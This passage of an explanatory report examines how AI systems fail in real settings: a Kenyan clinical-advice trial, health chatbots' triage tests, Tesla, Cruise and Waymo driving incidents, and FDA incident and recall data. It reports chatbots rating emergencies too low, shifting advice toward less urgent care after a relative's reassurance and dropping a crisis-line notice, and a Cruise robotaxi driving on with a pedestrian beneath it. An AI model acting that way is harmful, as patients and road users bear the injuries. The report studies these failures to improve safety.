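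The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that clinicians can ignore. On the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would have taken more than 30,000 patients. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Serious harm is even harder to measure. There were 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. But if the tool seriously harmed one patient in 1,600, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing no such case in a group of 4,693. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the same rate of harm would mean 250 patients harmed annually. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in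 rare events such as hospital admission.

The three Kenyan studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they measure different stages of the pathway from output to harm that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe. The error reductions that Korom and colleagues reported imply that their raters saw a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet of the patients from those visits who answered a follow-up call, only 4.3% said they weren't feeling better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic evidently recover within days, even when a physician would criticise their treatment. A tool could therefore prevent many such errors without much effect on recovery at two weeks.

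Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. The trial's expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and the panel thought the clinician's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some clinicians in the comparison group had presumably used AI Consult before and learned from it, which would also reduce the difference between the groups.

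### Members of the public using the same models

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice has no clinician to take a history or reject a bad suggestion. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of American adults who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

In a randomised study from Oxford, Bean and colleagues tested how well 1,298 members of the public could use language models to judge medical scenarios. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models had the medical knowledge, so most of the drop in accuracy must have come from the exchange between person and model.

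That loss can occur before the model answers or afterwards. According to Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, controlled studies suggest that people leave out symptoms when they describe a problem and misapply advice even when it is correct. The two losses multiply:

Share of users who reach the right answer ≈ share who supply the necessary facts × share of these who get a correct answer × share who then understand and accept it

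Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of users supply the necessary facts, the model gives 95% of those users a correct answer, and 60% of the users who get a correct answer take it in. About 34% of all users then reach the right conclusion. A perfect model would raise this only to 36%, but getting 90% of users to supply the facts would raise it to 51%. This calculation is a simplification, since a user or a model may guess correctly from an incomplete description, but it shows why a very accurate model can still help few people.

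### Tests of urgency and a bystander's reassurance

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot service for health questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, Ramaswamy and colleagues had tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. For each one, the chatbot had to recommend monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to non-urgent cases, but never an emergency department visit.

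The 52% figure comes from four cases of two illnesses, severe asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, the chatbot identified an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In 128 further responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no such errors. The test therefore shows a weakness with some illnesses that worsen over hours, but it doesn't show that the chatbot misses half of all emergencies.

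In some variants, a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. This reassurance made no significant difference in clear-cut cases. In borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two levels of urgency, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses with reassurance and 8 of 240 without it. Of these 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. The effect seldom made the advice unsafe, since 30 of the 32 responses that shifted after reassurance stayed within the range the doctors accepted. It could still matter at home, where people naturally mention that a relative thinks it's nothing. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) lists bystander reassurance as a trigger to record when hospitals review AI failures.

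An irrelevant detail can also make the service omit a crisis-line notice. The service showed the notice in all 16 responses to a message describing suicidal thoughts, but in none of 16 when the same message also mentioned normal blood test results.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' error rate depended heavily on how they had to answer. The study used one variant of each case, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 52%. On the matching variants, ChatGPT Health had rated one of the four emergencies too low.

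| Form of the case and the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
| --- | --- |
| Original wording, one of four letters | 17% |
| Patient-style message, one of four letters | 21% |
| Patient-style message, answer in the model's own words | 50% |

In every free-text response that counted as an error, the model recommended same-day care, which the scoring placed one level below an emergency. So the 50% doesn't mean that the models told half of these patients to stay at home. In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to go to hospital depended on something the patient still had to check or report. Such conditional advice is sensible in a conversation, but it protects only patients who read the whole answer, make the check and understand the result. Neither urgency test involved real patients, so neither could measure how many would do this.

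### Faults in the model and faults in the exchange

A better model can correct some of these faults, such as discounting a warning sign in asthma. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three more recent models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 4 of 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that even weak models reliably escalated clear emergencies.

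A generally stronger model isn't always better at judging urgency. In *PatientAgentBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 36% of the triage tests, while the smaller Gemini 3 Flash passed 60%. Users also can't rely on a model's stated confidence to spot its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), each message contained all the necessary facts, but the chatbots still rated 23 emergencies too low, each time with high confidence.

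When patients use a model at home, it has to ask for relevant facts they haven't mentioned. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this. They wrote four cases that began with a vague message and became more worrying later. In one, the patient wrote about vomiting and "maybe food poisning", and only later mentioned having diabetes and skipping insulin, which pointed to possible ketoacidosis.

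In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the models began by asking about chronic illness or regular medicines. The models did better when the first message sounded alarming, and all three responded to "chest hurt" with questions and a list of emergency signs. A patient who doesn't realise that a symptom is serious is therefore less likely to be asked the question that would show it is.

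Asking for a missing fact too late is a problem even if the patient supplies it. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) found that models gave too much weight to the opening complaint when the facts of an emergency case arrived one at a time. A patient may also stop reading a long answer before reaching the questions at the end.

Hua and colleagues then instructed the models to ask the most important questions first, correct unsafe plans and finish with a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. With these instructions, no first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered, and 10 of the 12 conversations contained a summary, compared with none before. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply. The researchers ran each case only once per model under each condition,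 so the exact counts could easily change. Still, the instructions improved the order of the conversation much more clearly than the choice of questions. A patient at home may never learn which fact was missing, whereas a clinical officer at Penda gets a red alert when vital signs are missing from the record.

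## Automated driving in poor visibility and unusual road scenes

Several of the conditions that trouble medical AI also affect driving software. Low sun can spoil a camera image, much as bright rooms spoiled retinal photographs in Thailand. A driver who has to take over may have only a second or two to do so. Crash and mileage data are more available for driving than for most of the medical cases, because companies in the United States must report crashes and some publish how many miles their cars have driven.

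### The conditions a car is built for

An operational design domain is the set of stated conditions (place, weather, speed, users) for which a company has designed its system. A robotaxi, a taxi without a driver, has a fairly concrete one. In June 2022 California first allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides, within these limits:

- Place: selected streets in San Francisco
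- Hours: 10 p.m. to 6 a.m.
- Speed: up to 30 mph
- Weather: no heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow

The state later expanded the permitted area and hours. A sepsis model could similarly be limited to adults in an emergency department whose records already contain a complete blood count.

Limits like these protect people only if the system, or someone monitoring it, detects when conditions are outside them. They also can't cover every event that might happen on a permitted street in permitted weather.

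### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. Glare, fog and dust can obscure a camera's view, so the company added software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

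In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software over four crashes in reduced visibility, in one of which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the software either did not detect that the cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed more crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

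A warning that late is nearly useless. Most drivers respond within 1.5 seconds to an obvious hazard straight ahead but take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected one at night, according to research summarised by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. At 65 mph, a car travels about 44 metres in 1.5 seconds and 87 metres in three. A driver who has been leaving the driving to the software may well need longer to respond.

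Tesla's software seems to have kept driving on images it should have rejected, unlike Google's eye-screening software, which rejected too many photographs. Making Tesla's software stricter would cause more false alarms, which drivers can learn to ignore, as clinicians do. NHTSA has asked Tesla what it changed to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the software miss more real problems.

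Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes, which suggests that it would not have helped in the other six. Tesla has also said that a new way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates glare, but even if it does, processing cannot restore a view that fog or dust has blocked.

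In March 2026 NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. It estimated that the analysis covered 3.2 million vehicles and listed six more incidents to examine. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA focuses largely on the driver. It suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD could no longer see properly, or that they had to intervene. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Those changes make false alerts less annoying but also make real ones easier to miss.

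Another question in the letter is whether Tesla's publicity matches what the system can do. The examples include Elon Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which would mean that its operational design domain has no weather limits. A driver who believes this statement has little reason to take over when fog sets in.

Glare can also weaken driver monitoring, because drivers tend to put on sunglasses in the same low sun that blinds the outside cameras. Tesla mainly monitors drivers with a camera that tracks their eyes, and Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that, according to the owner's manual, the camera won't work if sunglasses hide their eyes.

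The case is still open on the public record. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of Tesla's 24 answers to 23 September, and Digital Trends' overview, which covers events up to October, lists no outcome. The agency has raised concerns but has not concluded that the cars are defective. On the evidence so far, the problem began at the sensor, and a late handover to the driver then led to a crash.

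### How a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco crossed a road against the pedestrian signal. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events in the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by Exponent. Times are in seconds before or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

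| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −7.9 | She enters the crossing. The robotaxi, at about 5.5 mph, soon predicts that she will cross its lane and keeps accelerating. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. |
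| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after about 20 feet. |

The first impact and the dragging had different causes. When the woman entered the robotaxi's lane, braking immediately would have avoided hitting her, but few human drivers could have reacted in 0.78 seconds. A cautious driver might have slowed earlier, after seeing someone stranded in the next lane. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide.

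The dragging was much easier to avoid. Cruise had programmed its cars to either stay put or pull out of traffic after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car made the wrong choice because its software lost the woman's location, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about where the car was. Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have known something had happened and would have checked before driving on.

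Just before the impact, the car's own body hid the woman from its lidar, which measures distance with laser light. But a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were. Exponent found no part of the hardware or software that had stopped working as designed, but that design could not interpret this scene. Restricting the car to certain weather or speeds would not have helped, because the collision happened on an ordinary city street at under 20 mph.

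The handover to a person also came too late. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The car had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman recommends a short wait for remote help after any collision. That would block traffic more often, and the city had already criticised Cruise for stranded cars that obstructed streets and emergency crews. But blocking traffic for a few minutes is justified when someone may be under the car.

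### How rare was the scene?

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over five million miles. If the estimate is right, they had about a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision over that distance, so the company was unlucky, but not extraordinarily so. A fleet driving a million miles a week could expect one every ten weeks at the higher rate and about every two years at the lower rate.

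Cruise made the estimate after the event from its own simulations and driving records, and the tenfold range shows how uncertain it was. The estimate also covers only one kind of rare scene. Earlier in 2023, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* described another, in which the software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles. The company fixed that problem with an update and said the scenario would not recur. Even if each kind of scene is rare, rare scenes as a whole can be fairly common.

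A developer can't foresee every unusual road scene, but it can choose what the car does after hitting something it can't identify. Cruise recalled 950 automated driving systems in November 2023 and said that, with the new software, the car in the crash that prompted the recall would have stayed where it was.

### What Cruise told the regulators

A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had stopped. Cruise's staff learned of the dragging through a company-wide message at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the collision. More than 100 employees knew by the time Cruise representatives met regulators later that day. The representatives planned to play the full video and answer questions, but not to point out the dragging themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

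Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to mislead the regulators. It did not interview the regulators, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both commissioned reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

Cruise sent NHTSA the full video before filing its first written report on 3 October, but neither that report nor the next one, on 11 October, mentioned the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit later that month. Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million for breaking the reporting rules, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Cruise Agrees to Consent Order with NHTSA*.

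The company's response damaged the evidence, though it did not cause the woman's injuries. The defect was in what the car did after it first stopped, but anyone who relied on the written reports would have classed the event as an ordinary collision caused by another driver.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign. In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around such a bus while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus had partly blocked the driveway the robotaxi was leaving, and that the lights and sign were not visible from the car's position.

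The sensors' view can't explain the events in Austin, Texas, where the school district counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars in the first months of the school year. At least five came after Waymo said it had updated the software to solve the problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars. The company reported no injuries.

Stopped school buses are common, appearing on the same streets twice every school day. The main cause seems to have been how the software handled them, and Waymo's first repair did not fully work. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, which would have narrowed the operational design domain until the repair was shown to work, but Waymo declined.

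Tesla's 2023 recall of its older Autopilot system raised the same difficulty, since a company can send out an update quickly but it can take months of driving to show whether it worked. Tesla sent an update to about two million cars, and four months later NHTSA opened a new inquiry because cars with the update were still crashing.

### Crash reports and miles driven

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes that involve driverless cars or driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's. For driver assistance, the order covers only the more serious crashes in which the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. In 2023 companies had one day to report a severe crash, and NHTSA has since extended this to five days. The Tesla investigation began with such reports.

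The reports have gaps. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result. Companies can also ask the agency to withhold details from the public. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes how redactions limit what the public can learn from the records. If the account of a crash is redacted, an outsider can't tell whether glare or fog contributed to it.

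The order also doesn't provide miles driven, so no one can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so anyone can calculate its rate. For Tesla, NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, split by model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or the driver was in control.

Even that would not settle the visibility question, because the regulator would also need the miles driven in poor visibility. Suppose FSD had nine crashes in a billion miles, or 0.9 per 100 million. If all nine happened in glare, fog or dust, and only 1% of the miles did, the rate in those conditions would be 90 per 100 million. A good average can therefore hide a condition in which a system is a hundred times as dangerous. (Medical incident reports usually lack even the total number of uses.)

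### Robotaxis and human drivers

In a peer-reviewed study published in 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The method alone is unlikely to explain differences that large.

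The main objection to the comparison is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a robotaxi can beat it without being safer than a sober person in a new car. Human crash figures also depend on what people tell the police, and researchers have to estimate the number of unreported crashes. The objection matters less to pedestrians, who are exposed to drunk drivers as well as sober ones.

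The mileage was also too small to show much about deaths. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 deaths over the distance Waymo studied. A fleet with the same death rate would have had no deaths about half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that robotaxis kill fewer people per mile than average drivers would take about 250 million miles without a death, and more if there were any.

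A crash rate also leaves out the school bus incidents in Austin, because none of the cars hit anyone. The incidents were near misses at most, and the district found them by checking recordings from cameras on the buses.

### What does not carry over to medicine

A collision is usually obvious within seconds, and a car's cameras record it. A hospital may need days to learn that a sepsis score was wrong, and it may never learn of a heart rhythm that a filter suppressed. On the night of the Cruise collision, even an obvious outcome took hours to reach the people who needed to know, but they could recover the whole sequence from the car.

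A robotaxi company also controls nearly everything that affects its system. Cruise wrote the software, owned the cars, hired the remote staff and could halt the whole fleet, as it did on 26 October 2023. With a sepsis alert, by contrast, the vendor writes the model, the hospital sets the threshold, the laboratory supplies the data and a nurse decides what to do, so a fault can involve several organisations that each see only part of it. Tesla is in between, since it controls the software but not the driver.

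A car on a city street can usually stop and wait for help when its software can't interpret the scene, though on a fast road in fog, stopping may be as dangerous as going on. A hospital can switch off a model, but the patient is still ill, and someone has to decide on treatment with whatever information is left.

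## What incident reports show and what they leave out

After a robotaxi crash, investigators can replay the car's recordings and compare the number of crashes with the miles driven. When a medical device goes wrong in the United States, the public record is usually a short written report in the FDA's MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. These reports can show that a fault exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it occurs or which conditions cause it. Many AI failures never produce a report.

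### Who reports to MAUDE

Manufacturers, importers and health care facilities must report certain events. A manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that its device may have caused or contributed to, and malfunctions that would probably cause a death or serious injury if they happened again. It usually has 30 days after learning of the event, or five if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily.

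Each report combines coded fields with a written account. The fields include the device, the date and place of the event, the reporter's occupation and an event type, usually malfunction, injury or death. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and found more gaps in them than in reports on devices in general.

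| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place of the event | 100% | 90% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The coded fields in incident reports never record where an AI device was used, which is the most basic deployment condition. The written account sometimes does, but the manufacturer usually writes that account and has an interest in how it reads.

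### 266 reports, 184 of them about one machine

Between January 2015 and October 2021, the FDA received at least 266 reports about 25 devices that use machine learning. Researchers who classified the reports attributed 82% to problems with data input and 7% to the way people used the device. A finer breakdown suggests that bad data is not the main danger in medical AI, despite the 82% figure.

| Where the problem arose | Reports | Share |
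| --- | --- | --- |
| Data input: the device captured no data | 203 | 76% |
| Data input: the device captured flawed data | 15 | 6% |
| The algorithm or other software in the device | 28 | 11% |
| The display of results | 1 | under 1% |
| Use: wrong settings, calibration or positioning | 11 | 4% |
| Use: against the device's instructions or purpose | 7 | 3% |

(The published categories add up to 265.)

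Most of the 203 reports in the first row describe machinery faults, such as an X-ray arm that moved by itself, a part that overheated or came loose, or a scan that stopped halfway. The researchers classed these as input problems because the algorithm received nothing to analyse, which is logical but provides little information about AI. Only 15 reports describe flawed data, such as cut-off images or suspicious oxygen readings, compared with 25 that attribute the problem to an error by the algorithm itself.

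One mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports. If nearly all of those 184 were input problems, as seems likely, input problems make up only a little over 40% of the reports on the other 24 devices.

The finding about use is based on only 18 reports, but it holds up better. Ten of the 18 use problems harmed someone (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 device problems (13%). Use problems were 4.2 times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Leaving out the mammography machine barely changes this. According to the published list of harms, roughly 9 of 17 use problems and 8 of 65 device problems on the other devices harmed someone.

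Even so, the ratio doesn't show that a user's mistake is four times as dangerous as a device fault. A manufacturer has to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it could be dangerous next time, but it will rarely hear about a user entering a wrong setting that harms nobody. Suppose users make 100 mistakes and ten cause harm. If the FDA receives reports of all ten but only eight of the 90 harmless ones, 10 of the 18 reports, or 56%, will involve harm, when the true rate is 10%.

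Near misses also seem to be underreported. Only 11 reports describe a harmful event that someone prevented, while 43 describe actual harm. Staff presumably catch far more mistakes than that, but have little reason to report them.

"Harm" also covers a wide range of outcomes. In 23 of the 43 cases, the harm was extra exposure to X-rays, mostly because staff had to repeat a scan. Two reports describe deaths. In one, a user had replaced the manufacturer's ultrasound settings, and the scan failed to show a leaking heart valve. The other was an anonymous complaint about insulin-dosing software, and the manufacturer could not confirm the complaint.

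Single accounts can be more useful than the totals. One describes a radiotherapy planner who was working from home during the pandemic on a laptop with a small screen. The planner accidentally moved the treatment target, the review that should have caught the mistake missed it, and the patient's first treatment went to the wrong place. A hospital can act on that, by requiring a larger screen or a better check, without knowing how often it happens. (Five of the seven reports in the table's last row are the heart attacks during which a consumer ECG device gave a "normal" result.)

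### A different list of AI devices

Two products account for 63% of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues examined. A laboratory system that identifies microbes had 319 reports, and a blood glucose monitor had 275.

The two studies differ on which AI device seems to fail most partly because they counted different devices as AI. Babic and colleagues used the FDA's list of AI devices. The researchers who classified the 266 reports checked for themselves whether each device used machine learning and left out blood glucose meters because they found no evidence that the meters did.

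A long list of reports doesn't show that a product is bad, either. It may have many users, or its manufacturer may be unusually conscientious about reporting. Some of the malfunctions reported for the glucose monitor were mistakes by users, one of whom had used expired test strips. Only two reports concern a system that lets staff monitor patients' hearts remotely, but both describe it failing to pass on emergency alerts. These two may well point to a more serious hazard than most of the 275.

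The event types are unreliable too, and a researcher who counted only those would misread three cases. Two are the only deaths in the data, both of people who used the glucose monitor, and neither account linked the death to the device. In the third case, software that analyses heart scans gave a negative result for a patient who later turned out to need urgent treatment. The database records an injury, but the company traced the wrong result to one of its analysts, not to the software.

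### Why recall totals differ

Published recall totals for AI devices differ widely, although recalls look like firmer evidence because a manufacturer has accepted that something needs correcting. A recall doesn't always take a device off the market; the remedy for the TruDi curettes was a software update.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) counted 113 recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 43, although its list of devices is longer.

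| | Lin and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI devices on the list | 691 | 903 |
| Devices authorised up to | July 2023 | August 2024 |
| Recalls counted up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices with a recall | 40 (5.8%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Recalls in total | 113 | not given |

Most of the gap arises because one team counted 113 recall events and the other counted 43 devices, and manufacturers recall some devices repeatedly. One device in the first study had 27 recalls, and five devices accounted for more than half of the total.

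The remaining difference, between 5.8% and 4.8%, may come from timing. Every device in the first study had been authorised for at least 15 months when the researchers looked for recalls. The second study stopped counting recalls on the day its list of devices closed, so its newest devices had hardly any time to run into trouble. Half of the recalls in that study came more than 15 months after authorisation. Matching is also imprecise, because a product with several FDA clearances can appear as several devices. (The discussion in the first paper gives slightly different totals, 111 recalls of 39 devices.)

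Of the 113 recalls, 85 involved software, but a software fault need not involve AI. Ordinary programming errors can cause some of the reported faults, such as flipping an image or sending it to the wrong patient's file.

### Do use problems lead to recalls?

Ren and colleagues also combined MAUDE with safety notices from 18 European countries to see which reported problems were associated with recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjustment for other device features, the rate of recall over time (the hazard) was 3.33 times as high for devices with a usage problem.

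This is weak support for the finding that use problems more often involve harm. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with a tenfold increase and, barely, with no increase. Problems described too vaguely to classify had nearly the same hazard ratio, 3.09, which suggests that devices with reports of any kind are more likely to be recalled.

The order of events is also uncertain. Ren and colleagues recorded whether anyone had ever reported a problem, but not whether the report came before the recall. Manufacturers use the European notices to announce and explain corrections, so a recall could have produced the "usage problem" that appears to predict it.

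Hardware was more clearly associated with recalls. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. The hazard ratio was 4.45, with an interval well above 1 (1.92 to 10.66). Many of the officially recorded AI failures are probably equipment failures, as with the mammography machine.

The paper's main claim is that devices without a clinical performance study are recalled more often. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of these devices, compared with 2.6% of those with a study. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lee and colleagues that also found more recalls among devices without reported validation. However, the result the paper highlights from its adjusted model is modest (hazard ratio 1.39, interval 0.84 to 3.52) and is for devices whose paperwork didn't say whether there had been a study.

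The number of recalled devices with no linked incident report matters more for early warning. Lin and colleagues found no report for 26 of their 40 recalled devices, and Ren and colleagues found neither a report nor a European notice for 22 of their 43. Some reports surely exist under names the researchers couldn't match, but anyone relying only on incident reports would still have missed at least half of the recalled devices.

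### Failures that never become reports

MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device reports, doesn't record how often people use a device, so its reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate. The TruDi reports had the same problem. For some robotaxis, published mileage makes it possible to calculate a rate. Other gaps in incident reports matter more for AI than for a hip implant.

Incident reports seldom preserve the algorithm's input. Mui and colleagues point out that ordinary safety reporting isn't designed to keep the input, the output, the model version or the setting. Without the input and the version, nobody can rerun the case to see whether the mistake recurs.

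Incident reports also cannot always show whether the AI contributed to a failure. One product, for example, uses machine learning to trace the heart's arteries on a CT scan, then estimates blood flow through them with a conventional physics model. A wrong result could come from either step, a poor scan or an operator's mistake, and the person reporting it usually sees only the result.

Many AI failures aren't malfunctions in the FDA's sense. Suppose a model gives a patient an 80% chance of disease and the patient turns out to be healthy. That should happen to one in five patients given that score, so the single case doesn't show that the model is wrong. If the model gives 100 patients an 80% chance and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly overestimating the risk, but no report on an individual patient would show this. Babic and colleagues conclude that MAUDE has no way to report drift.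 Distribution shift, one of the best-documented conditions in the research on medical AI, therefore barely appears in the official record of failures.

Staff may also stop using a tool that doesn't help them. The British GP surgeries that stopped using their AI stethoscopes had no malfunction to report.

A lack of reports is therefore hard to interpret. The search that produced the 266 reports covered software that looks for blocked brain arteries in stroke patients, but found no reports about it. The FDA had warned doctors that misunderstanding the software's purpose could lead to missed diagnoses. The software may rarely fail, or it may miss blockages that doctors then find themselves or never learn about.

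Even people whose job is safety are often unsure whether they have seen an AI error. The patient safety nonprofit ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small to give a rate for hospitals, but the share who were unsure suggests that reporting systems could miss many errors if they rely on people noticing them.

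### Reviewing a single case

Mui and colleagues propose that hospitals review AI failures the way surgeons review deaths and complications, in meetings held to find causes without assigning blame. Reviewers would divide each case into four parts: the trigger that exposed a weakness, the mechanism that produced the risk, the clinical pathway by which the risk affected care, and the corrective action.

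One test case involves methotrexate, a drug that patients with rheumatoid arthritis take once a week and that can be fatal if taken every day. A new patient's records give the dose but not the frequency, and the label on the pill bottle says "daily". The language model recommends a daily refill.

- Trigger: an incomplete medication history and a wrong label
- Mechanism: the model accepted the label and didn't recognise a well-known hazard
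- Clinical pathway: a dangerous prescription, if the doctor signs it
- Corrective action: an automatic check on how often the patient takes methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review of risky refills

Incident reports are more useful when they separate the trigger, which is the deployment condition, from the mechanism. A hospital that recorded only "wrong dose recommended" might ask the vendor for a better model. If it also recorded the trigger, it could fix the way it collects medication histories as well.

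Clinicians fill in a short form that covers the tool, their own role, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been and how someone noticed the problem. Where they can, investigators add the model version, the logs and the origin of the data. If logs are missing, the review records that as a weakness to correct.

The scheme has had little testing. Two reviewers classified five illustrative cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but both reviewers are among the paper's authors, and the cases were chosen to show how the scheme works. Real events with several causes will be harder to sort. The reviews also leave out patients who use a chatbot on their own. Because the reviews begin only after someone has noticed a problem, they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

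### Logging every use

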